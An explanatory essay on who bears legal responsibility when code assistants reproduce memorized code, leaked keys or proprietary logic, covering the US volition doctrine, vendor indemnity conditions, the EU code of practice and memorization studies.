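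Ordinary use of a code assistant comes close to an extraction test, because programmers routinely type function signatures, while few people type the first line of a novel into a chatbot. But a signature also narrows down what can sensibly follow, so easy extraction is weaker evidence of a stored copy for code than for a novel, unless controls show that the model could not have written the function without having seen it.

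Open-source licences complicate the question in a way the lyrics case did not, because they already allow copying on conditions. If the weights of an open model contain a copy of a function under the MIT licence, publishing them without the author's notice would seem to breach the licence, and including the notice would seem to cure the breach. A developer could publish the notices of every repository in its training data along with the model, though this would be laborious. The GPL would be harder to satisfy, since the whole model might have to be released under it. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells only the output, as GitHub does with Copilot, would not be distributing the copy in the weights, though it would still have made that copy.

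## Who is responsible for a copied output

Suppose a company trains a code model on public projects, and the model memorizes a forty-line route-planning function from a project under the GPL. Another company builds the model into a coding assistant. A programmer asks the assistant for a route planner and accepts the function it outputs. The programmer's employer then sells the finished product without its source code. The project's author recognizes the function and can prove copying in fact, although nobody in this chain intended to copy anything.

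Good faith is not a defence to infringement, but what each party knew can raise or lower the damages, cause a company to lose the protection of its vendor's contract, and make someone liable for another person's infringement.

| Party | What it knows | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which files it trained on | How many of them contain the function, and whether the model reproduces it |
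| Tool vendor | The prompt and the suggestion | Whether the suggestion matches an index of public code |
| Programmer | What they asked for | The match report, if the assistant shows one |
| Company that sells the product | Which assistants its staff use, and on which settings | Whether its code matches known open-source projects |

The last company in the chain knows the least about where the function came from, but it is the easiest to sue because it makes new copies itself whenever it distributes the product. Altai had to pay even though its managers didn't know where the code came from either.

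Independent creation would be the company's best defence, but the model's developer holds the evidence for it. The programmer can truthfully testify to never having seen the project, but only the developer knows whether the model was trained on it.

GitHub may be better protected than its customers. Under GitHub's current terms of service, anyone who posts code on the site lets GitHub and its affiliates train AI models on it, and agrees not to assert attribution rights against them for doing so. Authors could dispute whether this covers code they posted under earlier terms, or code that someone else uploaded without permission. The programmer and the employer get no such licence and still have to comply with the GPL.

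### Who presses the button

The author could also sue the tool vendor over the copy in the suggestion itself. The vendor would probably reply that the programmer made that copy. US courts hold a party directly liable only for "volitional conduct", meaning that the party must have caused the copying, not just owned a machine that others used to copy. *Looking for "the Person Who Actually Presses the Button"* (Clarida, 2025) traces this requirement to a California district court ruling from the 1990s. A critic of Scientology had posted church texts online, and the computers of the internet provider Netcom had automatically stored them. The court required "some element of volition or causation" on Netcom's part and found none.

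Appeals courts took the idea further, as the copyright blog Copyhype describes. In 2004 the Fourth Circuit held that a property-listings site was not directly liable for photographs its users uploaded, although its staff screened them first. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that when customers of the cable company Cablevision recorded programmes on its servers, the customer who pressed the button made the recording. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. Its majority ruled against the television streaming service Aereo in 2014 without mentioning volition, while Justice Scalia, dissenting, treated the volition requirement as established. Lower courts have continued to apply the requirement.

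The question of who made the copy became more important in 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Court held that a service provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended or actively induced it, not merely because it knew that customers infringed. If the programmer made the copy, a tool vendor that only knew its assistant sometimes repeated public code would probably escape both direct and contributory liability.

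The AI search company Perplexity used the Cablevision argument in its motion to dismiss a suit by The New York Times, saying that its users do the copying. The law firm Spencer West notes in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* that courts had not previously evaluated this theory for a generative AI search engine. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the end user might be the direct infringer. Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role, including how specific the prompt was.

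The analogy with Cablevision is weak where the user asked only for working code. A Cablevision customer chose a programme by name and knew the result would be a copy. Our programmer wanted a route planner and would have accepted any that worked. *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a student, Shane, who asks Claude for love-song lyrics and posts the song online without realizing that the words resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane's request produced the lyrics, but he did not choose the song they resembled. Someone who types "float Q_" to get Quake's function is much closer to the Cablevision customer.

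Scalia's dissent in *Aereo* also contains an argument against the vendors. He contrasted a copy shop, whose customers bring the originals, with a video-on-demand service, which chooses the content it offers. A model developer chose its training data, so it resembles the video service in that respect, although most of what its model writes is new.

Copyhype wants courts to apply ordinary principles of causation, under which several parties can cause one copy, instead of asking who pressed the button. Courts could then hold liable whoever could have prevented the copying most cheaply. For the route planner, that is the developer, which could have removed duplicates from its training data, or the vendor, which could have filtered the output, since the programmer would have had to search all public code. Internet providers that only pass data along, as Netcom did, would keep their protection.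 This approach seems to fit code models better than the button test, but no US appeals court has yet adopted it for them.

Courts abroad have already considered how much the provider contributed. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics rather than its users, whose prompts were simple. Chinese courts have taken different approaches. According to *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026), one of them looks for fault and considers how involved the provider was and how much control it had over the inputs and the output.

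### When nobody reads the code

A programmer who accepts an inline suggestion sees the suggested code and decides to keep it. An agent told to "add route planning to the app" may change dozens of files and run the tests. If the tests pass, the programmer may approve the result without reading it. The only human act is then a general request, which is hard to call a decision to copy anything. *Minds, Machines, and the Law*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, offers courts another option by arguing that a copying technology can itself be volitional enough to make its provider directly liable.

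GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate any output before using it, however much of it an agent has written.

Copilot's agent only highlights matches in its session log, so a company can have a link to the matching GPL project in its records before it ships the product. If nobody opened the log, the company can say that it did not actually know about the match. But a plaintiff could argue that the company was reckless. Recklessness can make an infringement wilful, which raises the maximum statutory damages for a work registered in time from $30,000 to $150,000. Companies can avoid this by collecting the flagged matches automatically and holding a release until someone has looked at them.

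### Who pays if the author sues

Customers bear much of the risk, so several vendors promise to defend business customers who face a claim over an assistant's output. This promise, called an indemnity, determines who pays but does not affect whether anyone infringed.

Microsoft makes this promise in its Customer Copyright Commitment. Under the contract as of August 2026, the customer is protected only if it has not disabled or evaded the product's safety systems and had sufficient rights to the material it put into the product. The customer also loses protection if it uses the output in a way that it "knows, or should know, is likely to infringe". The commitment does not cover trademark claims.

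For GitHub's products, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers to set the filter to "Block" or comply with the cited licences. An older version of the terms, *GitHub Offerings*, offered no defence unless the filter was set to "Block". A customer that asks for help has to show that it met the conditions, so it should keep a record of its filter settings over time.

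Agents make these conditions harder to apply. A company that sets the filter to "Block" seems to meet the filter requirement even if its agent lets matches through. But if the agent's log linked the function to a GPL project, Microsoft could argue that the company should have known that selling it was likely to infringe. A Microsoft community post also describes the defence as covering an "unmodified suggestion". The commitment's own conditions do not include that limit, but the licensing agreement behind them may. The limit would matter because programmers routinely modify suggestions.

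Companies that build their own coding tools on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service have to do more. They must turn on filters for known code and for attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, instruct the model not to infringe, test whether their product outputs third-party content, and keep the test report. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), these duties have applied since August even to customers who leave the default settings unchanged.

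Microsoft's terms also forbid customers from using "data extraction methods" on its generative AI services. The clause is probably aimed at scraping, but Microsoft could invoke it against an author's expert who runs an extraction test on Copilot. An expert would be safer testing the model under a court order.

GitHub's terms make individual programmers responsible for finding out whether output needs a licence, and require them to indemnify GitHub against claims over output they put into their products. According to GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025), the company extended its protection to preview features that year, without the usual cap on liability, but left out individual users. A freelancer who sold the route planner could therefore have to pay GitHub's legal costs, whereas GitHub or Microsoft might defend a large company over the same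 function.

Amazon covers the paid versions of Q and Kiro but not the free tiers, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in online contracts. The coverage excludes output generated from inputs that infringe someone's rights. Since an agent takes the existing codebase as input, copied code already in the project could give Amazon a reason to refuse coverage.

Anthropic defends business customers against claims over Claude's output, according to ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*. But its terms for individuals apply to programmers who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that the business terms from early 2024 excluded modified output and output combined with technology Anthropic had not supplied. Almost every company combines generated code with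 its own, so a strict reading of that exclusion would leave little protection for the software customers ship.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. They can show that they meet this requirement by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn against such uses in the documentation.

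These commitments apply whether the signatory runs its own assistant or supplies the model to another company, so the developer of the route-planning model could not rely only on the vendor's filter. Signatories must also name a contact for rights holders and handle their complaints, which would give the author a way to complain.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the AI Act as adopted, the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Code of Practice sets no similarity threshold or acceptable rate of regurgitation, so a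 regulator who accuses a developer of weak safeguards will have to choose a measure and defend it. Signing it does not protect a developer from a copyright claim.

### Leaked keys and passwords

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in published code, and a model can memorize them. Haviv and colleagues point out that copyright does not protect keys or phone numbers, so a claim over a copied key has to rest on another law. However, it is much easier to prove that a model memorized a key than that it memorized ordinary code.

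In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for Amazon's 20-character access key IDs as the letters AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits, a format with 36¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁴, possible values. If a billion such IDs were in use and models had written a billion random strings in that format, the chance of even one match would be about one in eight million. By contrast, any model that has learned Python will write the loop `for i in range(n):`.

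An expert does not need to train a reference model to test whether a code model memorized a random key, because a model that never received the key would not produce it. The key normally belongs to one account, so it also shows whose secret leaked, even if other people had copied the file. The expert still has to check that the key was not in the prompt and that the assistant did not read it from a file or the web. The key must also be real. Amazon's documentation uses the sample ID `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, which many tutorials repeat, so a model that outputs it has not leaked a secret.

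Huang and colleagues took GitHub files containing 18 types of credential, removed the credentials, and asked six code-completion tools to fill the gaps. They used 50 prompts per type and filtered out strings that were badly formatted or looked like placeholders, such as an ID ending in a row of X's. They tried only the types they could check harmlessly, such as keys for a payment test system. Two credentials worked, and more might have if they had tried the other types.

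An earlier study, *CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023), looked for personal data as well as passwords in the output of Codex, the model behind Copilot at the time. It collected five outputs for each of 512 prompts. A membership test and a search of GitHub reduced these 2,560 outputs to 124, and two researchers who read them found 43 leaks. Only four involved secrets such as passwords and private keys. In 30 cases the information concerned someone other than the person in the prompt, often someone mentioned in the same file.

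The evidence for those 43 leaks varies in strength. The researchers had no access to Codex's training data, so they treated a match on GitHub as a sign that the model had trained on the text. They also filtered outputs with a membership test, but when they tried it on CodeParrot, whose training data is public, about 84% of the outputs it kept were not memorized. The largest group of leaks, 15 of the 43, were dates of birth. There are only about 22,000 dates in sixty years, so a matching date is convincing evidence only if the name or other details around it match too, while a matching private key is convincing on its own.

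Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, so their rates are weak evidence about a current assistant. Secrets have remained in raw training data. In February 2025, Truffle Security reported nearly 12,000 working keys and passwords in one archive from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers train on. Leaks can also come from search, even if no model has memorized the content. The same month, the security company Lasso showed that Microsoft's chatbot, also called Copilot, could retrieve content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories that their owners had since made private, because the search engine Bing had kept copies.

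Whoever published a leaked key is the first to blame, and can limit the damage by cancelling it. But the developer and the vendor have less excuse for leaked keys than for copied code. They don't need a legal judgement or an index of public files to spot a string that starts with AKIA and has 16 more characters, and they can remove it from the training data or the output. StarCoder, one of the open models that Niu and colleagues tested, came from a project that had built a detector for personal information in code, though Niu and colleagues warn that such detectors make mistakes.

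EU data protection law is closer to the technical tests for memorization than copyright law is. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. An extraction rate is direct evidence of whether a model meets that standard. The person concerned doesn't have to show originality or a minimum number of copied lines. A vendor's promise to cover intellectual property claims would not normally cover a privacy claim.

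### Proprietary logic

Copying is harder to prove for a company's pricing rules than for a key, but easier than for a loop, because pricing rules often contain arbitrary choices. If a rule uses six percentages, and each could plausibly have been any of 20 values, there are 64 million combinations, so a model that reproduces all six almost certainly got them from somewhere. The thresholds in the Bulgarian commission table, an example of functional memorization, are evidence of this kind. But if the rule follows a published tariff or common industry practice, the number of realistic combinations may be close to one.

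The owner of leaked code would usually sue under trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret but allows others to discover it independently. The owner must show that the defendant improperly acquired, used or disclosed the secret. This usually requires proof that the defendant knew or should have known that the secret had been improperly obtained or disclosed. A developer that unknowingly trained on leaked code therefore has a much better defence than in a copyright case.

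Trade secrets may become more important as agents write more code. According to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, companies unsure whether copyright protects AI-generated software rely more on secrecy and keep people involved in their most valuable projects. An employee can undermine that secrecy without publishing anything, by using a personal GitHub account on confidential code. GitHub's terms let it train models on what individual users submit to its AI features, including code from private repositories, unless they opt out. Accounts under business agreements are exempt. An employer whose staff used personal accounts this way would have to explain how it had still taken reasonable steps to protect the code.
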